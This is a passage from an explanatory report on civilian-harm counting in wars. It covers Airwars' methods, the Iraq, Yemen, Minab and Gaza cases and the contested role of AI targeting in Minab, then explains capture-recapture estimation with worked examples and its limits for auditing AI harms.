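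| Discounted | Later evidence shows that the dead were fighters, that another party was responsible or that no civilians came to harm |

A separate grade covers who carried out the strike. It is "declared" if a military says it did and "likely" if at least two sources name the same side. In Gaza, Airwars found that local sources seldom name Israel because they take its responsibility for granted, so it grades the harm as "fair" if one source in a credible incident names the attacker. A "fair" grade in Gaza therefore rests on somewhat less explicit attribution than a "fair" grade elsewhere.

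Airwars records death tolls as ranges and has strict rules for the minimum. It takes the latest figure from each source, so if one outlet reports five deaths and later ten, while another reports eight, the range is eight to ten. It counts missing people only if a source says they died. If sources dispute whether a dead man was a civilian or a fighter, Airwars leaves him out of the minimum for both groups. But if no source raises the question, it assumes the dead were civilians, and it does not accept the attacker's word alone as proof that they weren't.

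Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis*, published in December 2024, applies these rules to the first 25 days of the war in Gaza, from 7 to 31 October 2023. It covers 606 incidents involving explosive weapons, of which 551 killed between 5,139 and 6,668 civilians in total and the rest caused only injuries. Airwars found many victims' names on family Facebook pages, and others in photographs of body bags, where people had written names on the bags or on scraps of paper pinned to the bodies. It identified the family names of more than 90% of the dead.

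More than 50 researchers and volunteers worked on the study, but when they ran the analysis in August 2024, about 200 incidents from the same 25 days were still waiting for review, along with more than 6,000 later ones. The backlog is one reason to treat 5,139 as a minimum. The assumption of civilian status could make that figure too high, because it counts fighters as civilians if no public source identified them as fighters. If 5% of the dead were misclassified this way, the minimum would be about 260 too high, but the 200 unreviewed incidents would probably add more deaths than that.

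### From cases to a rate

Dividing 5,139 deaths by 606 incidents gives an average of about eight and a half deaths per incident in which somebody reported harm. Deaths per strike cannot be calculated from the archive, because it has no entries for strikes that hurt no civilians, and so the total number of strikes (the exposure) is missing. The study also found that only 26 of the 606 incidents (4%) came with public evidence of a dead militant. This does not show that 96% of Israeli strikes missed their targets, because the archive leaves out every strike that killed only militants.

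To estimate a rate, an investigator has to start from a list of strikes compiled without regard to whether they harmed anyone. Airwars came close to this by starting from the more than 600 videos of strikes that the Israeli military posted in the first month of the war to show how precise they were. Airwars located 72 of the strikes, according to *The use of explosive weapons in videos and images*, and matched 17 of them to incidents in the archive. Those 17 strikes killed at least 448 civilians.

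At least 24% of the located strikes harmed civilians. Some of the other 55 may have too, if the harm went unreported or Airwars had not yet processed the report. The 24% is not an estimate for the whole campaign, because the military chose which strikes to show and only some clips contain enough landmarks to locate. An army would likely leave out strikes it knew had gone badly, which would make the real rate higher, but nobody outside the military knows how it chose.

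#### "The Uncounted"

*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), an investigation for The New York Times Magazine, examined the US-led coalition's air war against the Islamic State in Iraq. The two reporters visited nearly 150 bombing sites in the north of the country between April 2016 and June 2017. In three areas that the Islamic State had held, they set out to find every air strike, whether or not it had harmed anyone. They found 103 and gave the coordinates and date ranges to analysts at the American base in Qatar that ran the air campaign.

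Khan and Gopal found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian. Democracy Now! (2017) reported that the coalition's own data listed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157. Their rate is about 31 times the official one.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the coalition found its cases. It opened an inquiry when it noticed an irregularity in a mission or received an allegation, so its rate divided only the deaths that someone had noticed by the total number of strikes. Khan and Gopal went door to door at each site whether or not anyone had complained, which brought their probability of recording a death much closer to one.

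With about 100 strikes in the sample, the true rate for such areas could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 13% to 28%, and the range is wider if neighbouring strikes tend to have similar results. Even 13% would be 20 times the coalition's figure. A more serious weakness is that people lived in all three areas, whereas many coalition strikes hit front lines and open country, where there were few civilians. But this doesn't make the official count credible. At a rate of one in five, 445 strikes would be enough to produce the coalition's total of 89 with civilian deaths. That total could be right only if no more than about 3% of the coalition's 14,000 strikes were as dangerous to civilians as those in the sample and none of the others killed a civilian.

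The survey and the coalition may also have counted strikes differently. The coalition counted dozens of bombs on a compound as one strike, just as it did a single bomb on a lone vehicle. A surveyor who counts each wrecked building separately gets a larger denominator. If three buildings in one compound are hit and people die in one of them, the surveyor's rate is one in three and the coalition's is one in one. This mismatch would lower the survey's rate relative to the coalition's, so it cannot explain why the survey's rate is higher.

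The article quotes a spokesman for Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, who said coalition forces worked very hard to be precise. Three weeks after publication, the coalition had not publicly responded to the findings, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017). The coalition did admit to one of the errors the reporters described, a September 2015 strike that killed four members of the Razzo family in Mosul after the coalition mistook their home for an Islamic State headquarters.

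### Official and outside counts in Yemen

The United States is one of the few countries whose military reports publicly on the civilians it kills. Congress has required an annual report since 2018. The report released in August 2026 covers operations in 2025, including a seven-week campaign of more than 1,000 strikes against the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Airwars had documented the same campaign strike by strike, so the two counts can be compared.

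| | Incidents with civilian deaths | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 3 | 153 |
| Airwars | at least 30 | at least 224 |

The Pentagon accepted only a tenth of the incidents but about two thirds of the deaths, because two of the three incidents it accepted were very large. It accepted 80 deaths at the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars had at least 84, and 68 at a detention centre. The third incident was a strike on a house in Sanaa, where the Pentagon counted five deaths, slightly more than the three or four in Airwars' initial record. When both sides agree that an incident happened, their death tolls are close. They disagree about the other 27 or so incidents, which killed an average of two to three people each.

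About 0.3% of the strikes in Yemen killed civilians by the official count, and about 3% by Airwars' count, assuming one strike per incident. Airwars counted the incidents that people in Yemen had reported online, and nobody inspected the strike sites one by one. Its 3% is therefore not comparable with the 20% that Khan and Gopal found in Iraq, and the difference doesn't show that American targeting had improved.

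The Pentagon's report also omits whole campaigns. It lists no civilian harm from strikes the US declared in Nigeria and Syria in 2025, and it leaves out the attacks on boats that the government says carried drug traffickers. Anyone using it to calculate a rate for all US operations would have to remove those strikes from the denominator too.

The two counts are not independent. Airwars had referred all three accepted Yemen incidents to the US military, and it supplied more than 70% of the civilian-harm cases that the military investigated over the years. A military that mostly investigates what outsiders send it will seldom find a case they missed, so the lack of extra cases in the official list is poor evidence that the outside list is complete. The lack of an official finding is also little evidence for or against an incident, because most incidents are never assessed. Across all the conflicts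 in its archive, Airwars listed 385 incidents in July 2026 that the military concerned had judged credible, 2,332 that it had rejected and 8,129 that it had not assessed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war. Few strikes have drawn so much outside investigation, so the case gives a good idea of how much public evidence can establish.

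Foreign investigators could not visit. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs from social media, recorded just after the strike or during the rescue. Witness accounts put the first explosion at the school between 11:16 and 11:20 a.m., about an hour and a half after the bombing of Iran began. Teachers had already started phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children.

#### The weapon and the attacker

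Iran's Mehr News Agency released a video of a missile hitting the Revolutionary Guard's military base next to the school. The video shows smoke already rising from around the school. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated the video and identified the missile as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Munitions experts also identified photographed fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk (Airwars, 2026). The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

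Neither piece of evidence is conclusive alone. The video shows a hit on the base, not the school, and the experts saw the fragments in pictures posted from Iran, whose government wanted the US blamed. But the two are consistent with each other and with later statements by US officials. In March, anonymous US officials told several newspapers that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible. In May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the strike "correlated" with an American one. He would not say that the US was responsible, and President Trump has said "I don't think it was us". Airwars still grades the harm as "fair" and the strike as "likely", because its higher grades require an official admission.

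#### The target

Satellite images show that the school building was once part of the base and that a wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and an entry in a local business listing, and that playground markings were visible from above. This evidence shows that a careful check could have identified the school, but not what the planners believed they were hitting. The public depends on officials, nearly all of them anonymous, for that information. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that, according to one official, an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the finding never reached the staff who developed targets.

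#### The death toll

Doctors had at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day, and state media soon settled on a toll of 168. In April the county prosecutor lowered it to 156, including a fetus, after DNA tests on previously unidentified remains. Airwars looked for independent sources for each name on the prosecutor's list and excluded names with only one source from its minimum count. It now gives a range of 157 to 168 dead, including 123 named children aged 13 or younger. (Another passage in the same record gives a minimum of 152, apparently left over from an earlier version.) A UN mission also arrived at 157. These counts agree closely for an event behind an internet blackout, though reaching them took months.

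#### What part AI played

None of this evidence bears on the role of AI, because a Tomahawk that hits its coordinates leaves the same crater whether a person or an AI system proposed them. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, and within weeks members of Congress were asking whether it had picked the school, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The answers have come from people whose claims outsiders cannot check.

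Press reports disagree about what caused the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attribute the error to people working with outdated information. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen anonymous sources and reported that the probable cause was a mistake in the intelligence on the target list. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had looked into whether AI models or other software were to blame, and that Anthropic's language model, Claude, does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Then in October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's report and adds that David Petraeus, a retired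 general, believes AI helped with the targeting but a human made the final decision.

These accounts could all be true. If Maven recommended the site because people had failed to update a database that still listed it as part of a base, one official could fairly call that a human error and another could call it an AI recommendation that killed children. On-the-record statements do not establish what happened. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described in March what Maven did in the war generally, such as merging radar, satellite and drone data and matching targets to the units best placed to strike them. His description shows that the system was used during the campaign, but only the targeting records could show whether it produced this target.

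The military has studied those records. Egypt Independent reported that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. A US official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published them. By comparison, after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details within a month.

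### Where reports are scarce

Open-source investigators depend on people who can see a strike and tell others about it. Iran shut down the internet within hours of the first strikes, and the shutdown was still in force in late April, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). Families in Minab were afraid to talk, and people were reportedly arrested for contacting foreign media. For long stretches, most of the available material came from the state.

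Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) identified at least 130 incidents of civilian harm in the first 24 days. In Gaza, Airwars had found more than 800 in 25 days. Yet Airwars also found that strikes hit more sites in the opening days in Iran than at the start of the campaign in Gaza. The strikes in Iran may have hit fewer homes, or news of many deaths may never have reached anyone outside the country, and we can't tell which from the incident counts alone.

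Sometimes there is so little information that a comparison isn't worth making. Airwars left Russia's war in Ukraine out of its Gaza study because official and unofficial information about victims was so restricted. It did compare Gaza with the battle of Mosul in Iraq, where only 4% of victims had been publicly identified, against 90% in Gaza. The deadliest month Airwars had recorded before Gaza was March 2017 in Iraq, when at least 1,470 civilians were killed, less than a third of the Gaza figure. If Airwars recorded 90% of the deaths in Gaza and only 26% of those in Iraq, the true tolls would be equal. The naming rates make it hard to assume that the two recording probabilities are the same, though they don't prove that Airwars missed so many deaths in Iraq, because a victim can be counted without a name.

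Famous events also get more complete records than obscure ones. Reuters, the Associated Press, Bellingcat and Human Rights Watch all investigated the Minab strike, and Airwars spent months building family trees of the dead. A strike that killed two people in a village the same week would have received far less attention. The group Human Rights Activists in Iran counted at least 217 children killed by 23 March. If its count includes the 123 whom Airwars lists for Minab, that one strike accounts for 57% of them. That share partly reflects how deadly the strike was, but an analyst who relied on such a list would probably overestimate the share of deaths caused by large, well-known mistakes.

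A second list can show how much the first one missed. Airwars searched the first list from Gaza's health ministry for nearly 3,000 full names of civilians whose deaths people had reported online in the first 17 days of the Gaza war, and found 75% of them. This is good evidence that the ministry had not invented its list, but the list still lacked up to a quarter of these people, depending on how many matches Airwars missed because of spelling. Capture-recapture estimates use this kind of overlap between lists.

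## How capture-recapture estimates unrecorded harms

If the names Airwars collected in Gaza were a fair sample of everyone who died in those 17 days, the health ministry's list would include about 75% of the dead, and the true toll would be a third higher than the number listed. Capture-recapture turns this reasoning into a formula. The name comes from ecology, where biologists mark a catch of fish, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The idea is much older. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) reports that John Graunt used a similar method to estimate London's population in 1661, and that statisticians have argued about its assumptions for nearly two centuries.

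### Two lists

Suppose a bombing campaign killed an unknown number of people, $N$. List A, from hospitals, has 400 of them. List B, from a monitoring group, has 300, and 120 people are on both lists.

Let $p_A$ be the recording probability for list A, and $p_B$ the one for list B. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, a death has a chance of $p_A \times p_B$ of being on both, so about $N p_A p_B$ deaths should be on both. The sizes of the lists, $n_A$ and $n_B$, give estimates of the two probabilities, $n_A/N$ and $n_B/N$. Writing $m$ for the overlap and substituting,

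$$m = N \times \frac{n_A}{N} \times \frac{n_B}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{400 \times 300}{120} = 1{,}000$$

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which can also be reached without algebra. List A has 120 of the 300 deaths on list B, or 40%. If the deaths on B are typical of all the deaths, then A's 400 deaths are 40% of the total.

The two lists together name 580 different people, which leaves 420 on neither. Multiplying the 280 people only on A by the 180 only on B, then dividing by the 120 on both, also gives 420. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used this calculation to estimate how many deaths were missing from both government and church records.

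Because the formula divides by the overlap, it tends to come out too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding one to each count:

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_A+1)(n_B+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{401 \times 301}{121} - 1 = 996.5$$

The correction hardly matters here. With lists of ten and eight deaths and a single match, though, Lincoln-Petersen gives 80 and Chapman gives 48.5.

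Chance alone would make the overlap vary if the same organisations could somehow compile their lists again. The usual approximation for the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{N(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}{p_A\,p_B} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.3} = 3{,}500$$

which makes the standard error 59 and the 95% interval about 884 to 1,116. The interval allows for chance and nothing else, so it is only as good as the assumptions behind the formula.

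### What the formula assumes

**A closed population** means, in ecology, that no fish enter or leave the lake between catches. For lists of the dead, it means that both lists cover the same period, area and kinds of victim. Suppose 500 people die in each of three months. List A covers the first two months and records 40% of the deaths, and list B covers the last two and records 30%. The lists again have 400 and 300 entries, but they share only 60, all from the middle month. The formula gives 2,000 deaths when there were 1,500.

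Entries that are not real cases also push the estimate up. If list A contains 100 people who did not die in the campaign, in addition to its 400 genuine entries, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,250. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* cites the general rule that if only one list has false entries, the estimate equals the correct one divided by the share of that list's entries that are genuine. Only half the entries in Mengesha and colleagues' chatbot records describe individual cases, so matching them against a list with no false entries would double the estimate.

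**Equal chances of being recorded.** People who kill often want to hide it, and families may be afraid to report a death. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, note that lists of homicides therefore over-represent socially visible victims, such as well-known people killed in daylight in a city. Suppose 500 people die in a city, where A records 60% of deaths and B records 50%, and another 500 die in the countryside, where A records 20% and B records 10%. The lists have 400 and 300 entries, as before, but the overlap is now 160, because city deaths are more likely to appear on both lists. The formula gives 750 deaths when there were 1,000.

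An analyst who knows where each person died can avoid the error by estimating the two areas separately, which gives 500 each. But splitting the data by place, age, sex and month soon leaves groups with hardly any overlap between lists. Newer methods instead model each person's chance of being recorded. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) extends them to records that lack some of these details, as many from Gaza do. These methods can adjust only for differences that appear in the records.

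Unequal chances of appearing on one list do not bias the estimate if the other list records everyone with the same probability. The estimate leaves out deaths that had no chance of appearing on any list, such as those of a family whose neighbours all died with them, and no adjustment can correct for this.

Lists also aren't independent when one directly influences another. In Yemen, for example, all three incidents that the Pentagon accepted were also on Airwars' list of at least 30. The formula then gives 30 × 3 / 3 = 30, which implies that no incidents are missing from both lists. This estimate is worthless because the official list was based on the outside one. AI incident databases that collect the same press reports have a similar problem.

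Lists can also overlap too little. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, give the example of clinics that turn away patients from each other's areas. The clinics' lists would share few names even if together they covered nearly everyone, so the formula would wrongly estimate a large unseen population.

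### Why two lists cannot show their own dependence

Statisticians measure dependence between two lists with an odds ratio:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{on both} \times \text{on neither}}{\text{only on A} \times \text{only on B}}$$

If $\theta$ is 1, the lists are independent. If $\theta$ is 2, the odds of being on list A are twice as high for deaths on list B as for deaths missing from it. Rearranging gives $\theta \times 280 \times 180 / 120$, or $420\theta$, deaths on neither list.

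| Odds ratio | On neither list | Total deaths | Share A recorded | Share B recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 | 790 | 51% | 38% |
| 1 | 420 | 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 840 | 1,420 | 28% | 21% |

In all three rows, 120 people are on both lists, 280 only on A and 180 only on B, so an outsider sees the same data whichever row is true. The lists give three counts, but there are four unknowns: the total, the two recording probabilities and the odds ratio $\theta$. Longer lists would reduce random error but would not help show which row is true. Calculating $\theta$ requires the number of people on neither list, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate.

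Differences among the people being counted can also make two lists dependent, even when neither list influences the other. This happens in the example with city and countryside deaths, where the odds ratio for all 1,000 deaths is 2.2.

An analyst with only two lists has to take the odds ratio from another source. In 2015, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics combined two databases and estimated that police had committed about 7,427 homicides in 2003–2009 and 2011. HRDAG, a group of statisticians who work on human rights abuses, argued in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* that this figure was probably too low, because killings with media coverage were more likely to get into both databases and the two may have drawn on a common source. In *How many police homicides in the US?*, Ball and Lum then borrowed estimates of dependence between lists from other countries, where HRDAG's partners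 had built several databases of homicides. This is better than assuming independence without evidence, but it depends on whether American police records overlap the way other countries' lists of killings do.

### Matching the records

The overlap is an estimate, because lists of the dead rarely share an identity number. Record linkage is the work of deciding whether two entries, perhaps with different spellings and ages a year apart, are the same person. A common approach, due to Fellegi and Sunter, compares two entries field by field and adds up a score. Agreement on a field adds more to the score if it is common among true matches and rare among random pairs, so sharing an unusual surname can count for more than sharing a popular one. Pairs that score above a threshold count as matches, and people check the doubtful pairs.

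Names can be a weak basis for matching records between lists. In one database from Sierra Leone, a single surname covered 18% of the records and the twenty most common surnames covered 74%. *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age* applied Chapman's formula to two other sources from that country, a hospital register and a population survey in Freetown. The researchers matched records on name and ten-year age band, and two of them reviewed every pair with a match probability above 20%, checking the case notes where necessary.

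Missed matches make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. If the analyst misses 20 of the 120 true matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200. False matches make the estimate too low, and adding 20 of them to the 120 true matches would reduce it to 857. Strict matching rules can cause large errors. *Probabilistic linkage of multiple data sources for estimating prevalence* found about 17,544 drug users in the records of both community treatment services and prisons in England, but only 13,731 of them matched exactly. If the looser matches are right, a two-list estimate based only on exact matches would be 28% too high.

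Carefully checking a sample of entries can correct the overlap. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, adds the estimated number of missed matches to the observed overlap and subtracts the estimated number of false ones. Suppose the first attempt finds 104 matches, giving an estimate of 1,154 deaths. The analyst then rechecks 100 of list A's 400 entries by hand and finds five missed matches and one false one. The net gain of four matches per hundred entries amounts to 16 across the list, so the corrected overlap is 120 and the estimate returns to 1,000. However, in Račinskij's simulations, when between a tenth and a fifth of the entries were rechecked, the standard error was two to three times what it would have been with perfect matching.

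The final estimate does not show whether the matching was poor. Theodoro (2026) had this problem in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, where inexact matching spoiled estimates made from AI agents' logs.

### Three or more lists

A third list lets the analyst measure some of the dependence between lists that can't be measured with only two. Suppose a newspaper's list, C, has 420 deaths. Each death now falls into one of eight possible combinations of lists, and the analyst can count the deaths in every combination except the one for deaths on no list.

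| | On C | Not on C |
|---|---|---|
| On both A and B | 40 | 80 |
| On A, not B | 80 | 200 |
| On B, not A | 60 | 120 |
| On neither A nor B | 240 | ? |

The totals for A and B are the same as before. Among deaths on list C, all four cells are known, and the odds ratio between A and B is 40 × 240 / (80 × 60) = 2. If the odds ratio is also 2 among deaths not on C, the empty cell is 2 × 200 × 120 / 80 = 600. Adding the 820 deaths on the lists gives 1,420, far above the 1,000 estimated from A and B assuming independence.

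Log-linear models generalise this. They write the logarithm of the expected count in each cell as a sum of terms. With $i$, $j$ and $k$ equal to 1 for deaths on A, B and C respectively, and 0 otherwise,

$$\log m_{ijk} = u + u_A i + u_B j + u_C k + u_{AB}\,ij + u_{AC}\,ik + u_{BC}\,jk + u_{ABC}\,ijk$$

The single-letter terms reflect how long each list is. The two-letter terms, called pairwise interactions, measure the dependence between two lists. The last term, the three-way interaction, measures how far the dependence between any two lists changes with membership of the third. That makes eight unknowns and seven counts, so analysts set the three-way interaction to zero. The expected count in the empty cell is then

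$$m_{000} = \frac{m_{111}\,m_{100}\,m_{010}\,m_{001}}{m_{110}\,m_{101}\,m_{011}} = \frac{40 \times 200 \times 120 \times 240}{80 \times 80 \times 60} = 600$$

The assumption is weaker than independence, but it still concerns unrecorded deaths. If A and B are independent among the deaths missing from C, the empty cell is 300. If their odds ratio among those deaths is 4, the empty cell is 1,200.

#### Choosing a model

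Analysts often drop some of the pairwise interactions too, because a model with fewer terms gives a more precise estimate. They usually choose which to drop using a score such as Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which improves as the model fits the counts better and worsens with every extra term.

In the worked example, a model with no interactions gives 1,245 deaths, but it fits badly. It predicts 102 deaths on A and C alone, where the table has 80. Allowing only A and B to depend on each other gives 1,353, and including all three pairwise interactions gives 1,420. The model that gives 1,353 has the lowest AIC because it fits almost as well as the 1,420 model with fewer interactions. But a good fit to the seven observed cells is weak evidence about the eighth, and *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (2023) warns that many practitioners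 don't realise how inadequate such scores are for this purpose.

Estimates from real data can be much less stable. In Britain, six kinds of organisation, including the police and charities, identified 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. Analysts combined the police and National Crime Agency lists, which left five lists, and only 221 people were on more than one. Binette and Steorts reran a published method that adds interactions between pairs of lists when they are statistically significant. The interval was 10,000 to 15,000 victims with a significance threshold of 0.02, but 10,000 to 30,000 with a very slightly lower threshold.

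The number of models of this kind to choose from rises from eight with three lists to nearly 7,000 with five and nearly 7.8 million with six. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) describes how Peru's truth commission replaced a six-list analysis with a three-list one to keep the work manageable.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, recommend keeping every interaction except the highest one. Dropping lower interactions as well makes the estimate more precise, but the error can be arbitrarily large if the dropped terms mattered. An analyst can use the data to test whether those lower interactions are needed, but no such test exists for the highest one.

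#### Bayesian models

Analysts can average over many models instead of relying on one. HRDAG (2015) released software that does this, giving more weight to models that the data and the analyst's prior beliefs support. This method works better with sparse data, and its intervals reflect uncertainty about which lists depend on each other. However, every model in the average assumes there is no highest-order interaction, so the averaging does not account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

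Another approach, latent-class modelling, is to assume that the dead fall into a few unlabelled groups, such as visible and hidden deaths, and that the lists are independent within each group. The city and countryside deaths would be two such groups if nobody had noted where each person died. The software uses the overlaps between lists to estimate the size of each group and the probability that each list records a death in that group.

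The overlaps between lists provide enough information for a model with only a few groups. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues proved that the data determine the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups, so even two groups need four lists. Binette and Steorts ran a popular version of the model with up to ten groups on at most five lists. With too few lists for the number of groups, the estimated total depends partly on the analyst's prior beliefs about the groups, and recording more deaths does not remove this dependence.

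#### Bounds on the dependence

Analysts who don't trust any single value for the odds ratio can state a range. Sun and colleagues show how to turn limits on the dependence between pairs of lists into limits on the total. In the two-list example, an odds ratio between 1 and 2 gives a total between 1,000 and 1,420 deaths.

A third list can narrow the range. If all three pairs have odds ratios between 1 and 2, lists A and B allow 1,000 to 1,420 deaths, A and C allow 1,400 to 2,100, and B and C allow 1,260 to 1,900. Only totals from 1,400 to 1,420 satisfy every condition. Sun and colleagues then widen the range to allow for chance. In an example this size, that would matter far more than the 20-death width of the original range. The data can also rule out a set of assumed limits on the odds ratios. If the analyst had capped the odds ratio for A and B at 1.5, those lists would allow at most 1,210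 deaths, and no total would satisfy every condition.

### The assumption that always remains

The lists show how recorded deaths are spread across the visible cells. To estimate the total, the analyst also needs the chance that a death is missing from every list. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues call the rule that links this chance to the spread across visible cells the identifying assumption. One such rule is that the lists are independent, and another is that the highest-order interaction is zero. Two analysts with different rules can fit the visible cells equally well and get totals that are arbitrarily far apart.

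Their example is the Kosovo war of 1999, for which four organisations' lists together contain 4,400 people killed. Setting the four-way interaction to zero gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval of 5,304 to 28,579. Assuming instead that the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists are independent gives 9,691, with an interval of 8,074 to 11,308. The smaller estimate is the two-list formula applied to those two lists (1,528 × 685 / 108).

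Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the estimate of 9,691 because they can give reasons for its assumption. Both organisations interviewed refugees from similar parts of Kosovo, and neither made an overt effort to seek out or avoid people who had spoken to another project. But with four lists, leaving out the highest-order interaction means assuming that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, and it is hard to say what facts about refugee interviews would make that true or false.

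The evidence for independence isn't conclusive. Human Rights Watch chose where to interview based partly on reports of abuses, which could have led it to deaths that the ABA was also more likely to hear about. An odds ratio of about 1.4 raises the estimate to 12,942, and one of about 2 raises it to 16,941. Two studies based on other data had estimated 8,000 and 12,000 deaths, which gives some support to the lower figure, although the interval around the 12,000 estimate extends to 18,300.

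Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that analysts who can't justify an identifying assumption should not publish an estimate. That advice is too strict if it also rules out bounds. An analyst can report the 4,400 people on the lists as a minimum, provided the entries are genuine and correctly matched, and add a table of totals for different odds ratios. Readers can then see which assumption each total requires. Restricting the odds ratio to a range is also an assumption, but an analyst may find it much easier to defend a range of 1 to 2 than a value of exactly 1.

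### What an auditor of AI gets from it

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between independent lists to estimate the total number of harms, and from that the recording probability. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* calculates the equivalent figure for a disease register by dividing the reported cases by the estimated true number. An auditor of AI with one list of 20 recorded harms cannot tell whether the total is 50 or 100, but a second, independent list could help. If the second list has 15 harms, the estimated total is 50 if six of them are also on the first list, and 100 if three are.

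A difference of three matches is weak evidence. The 95% intervals run from the number of harms on the lists up to about 76 in one case and 193 in the other. The method needs much longer lists than exist so far for most AI systems. However, an auditor who knew the recording probability for each year could check whether a rise in recorded harms came from the system or from better recording.

The estimated total covers harms from every cause. To calculate the AI's error rate from it, each record must show whether the AI took part, and the auditor must know how many outputs the AI produced. The auditor also has to separate harms caused by wrong outputs from those caused by a bad order or bad luck.

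Even when deaths are labelled, the labels may not be independent. Suppose AI took part in all the strikes that killed the 1,000 people in the two-list example, where the lists are independent. A leaked document reveals this for only half of the deaths, and both list-makers copy their labels from it. List A then has 200 deaths labelled as AI-related, list B has 150, and they share 60. The formula gives an estimate of 200 × 150 / 60 = 500 AI-related deaths. It misses the other 500 because the document doesn't cover them, so neither list could label them as AI-related.

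## How capture-recapture has performed in wars and on AI agent logs

A capture-recapture estimate depends on an assumption about cases that nobody recorded, so checking the estimate requires a better count from a source other than the lists used to make it. Surveys and later registers provide such a count for a few wars. In a 2026 experiment on AI agents, the researcher knew the true total from the start.

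### The estimate for Gaza

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) used three lists to estimate how many people died of injuries in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. The first came from the health ministry's hospital records. The second came from an online survey in which the ministry asked Palestinians inside and outside Gaza to report deaths, including each dead person's name, age, identity number and place of death. The researchers compiled the third by hand from obituaries on social media, as the NZ Herald reported.

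The researchers matched entries across the lists by identity number or name. Some entries lacked an age, a sex or a date of death, so they filled the gaps with plausible values 100 times, producing 100 versions of the data. They then fitted several models to the overlaps, each allowing a different pattern of dependence between the lists. All the models let a person's chance of being listed vary with personal details. Averaging the models gave 64,260 deaths, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, according to *Gaza*, a statement from the researchers' university, LSHTM.

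The official count therefore lacked 26,383 of the estimated deaths, or 41%, which makes the estimate 70% higher than the official count. Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, give the correct rule, which is to divide the reported deaths by the share of deaths that get reported, here 59%. Many people have misunderstood the 41%. For example, *Mortalidad por lesiones traumáticas en la Franja de Gaza* (Rodríguez-Salinas Pérez, 2025), published in a Spanish paediatrics journal, gives the estimate as 41% higher than the official count. That would be about 53,400 deaths, which is below the bottom of the study's interval.

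The ministry's list of names was less complete than its count. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* reports that the list dated 30 June 2024 had 28,185 people on it. That is 44% of the estimated deaths. An analyst needs names to connect deaths to particular strikes, so the lower percentage is the relevant one.

Recording seems to have been better at the start of the war. Tollast reported in *Israel's Gaza bombardment 'among deadliest for civilians' in modern warfare* that 75% of the names Airwars had collected were on the ministry's first list. A fall from 75% to 44% would fit LSHTM's explanation that the destruction of hospitals left the ministry less able to count the dead. But families who post about a death online may be more likely to get it onto an official list, in which case 75% is too high for the early weeks. The Airwars figure is also not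 a fully separate check on the study. According to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, Jamaluddine and colleagues built on Airwars' work with social media, so both depend on what people in Gaza posted.

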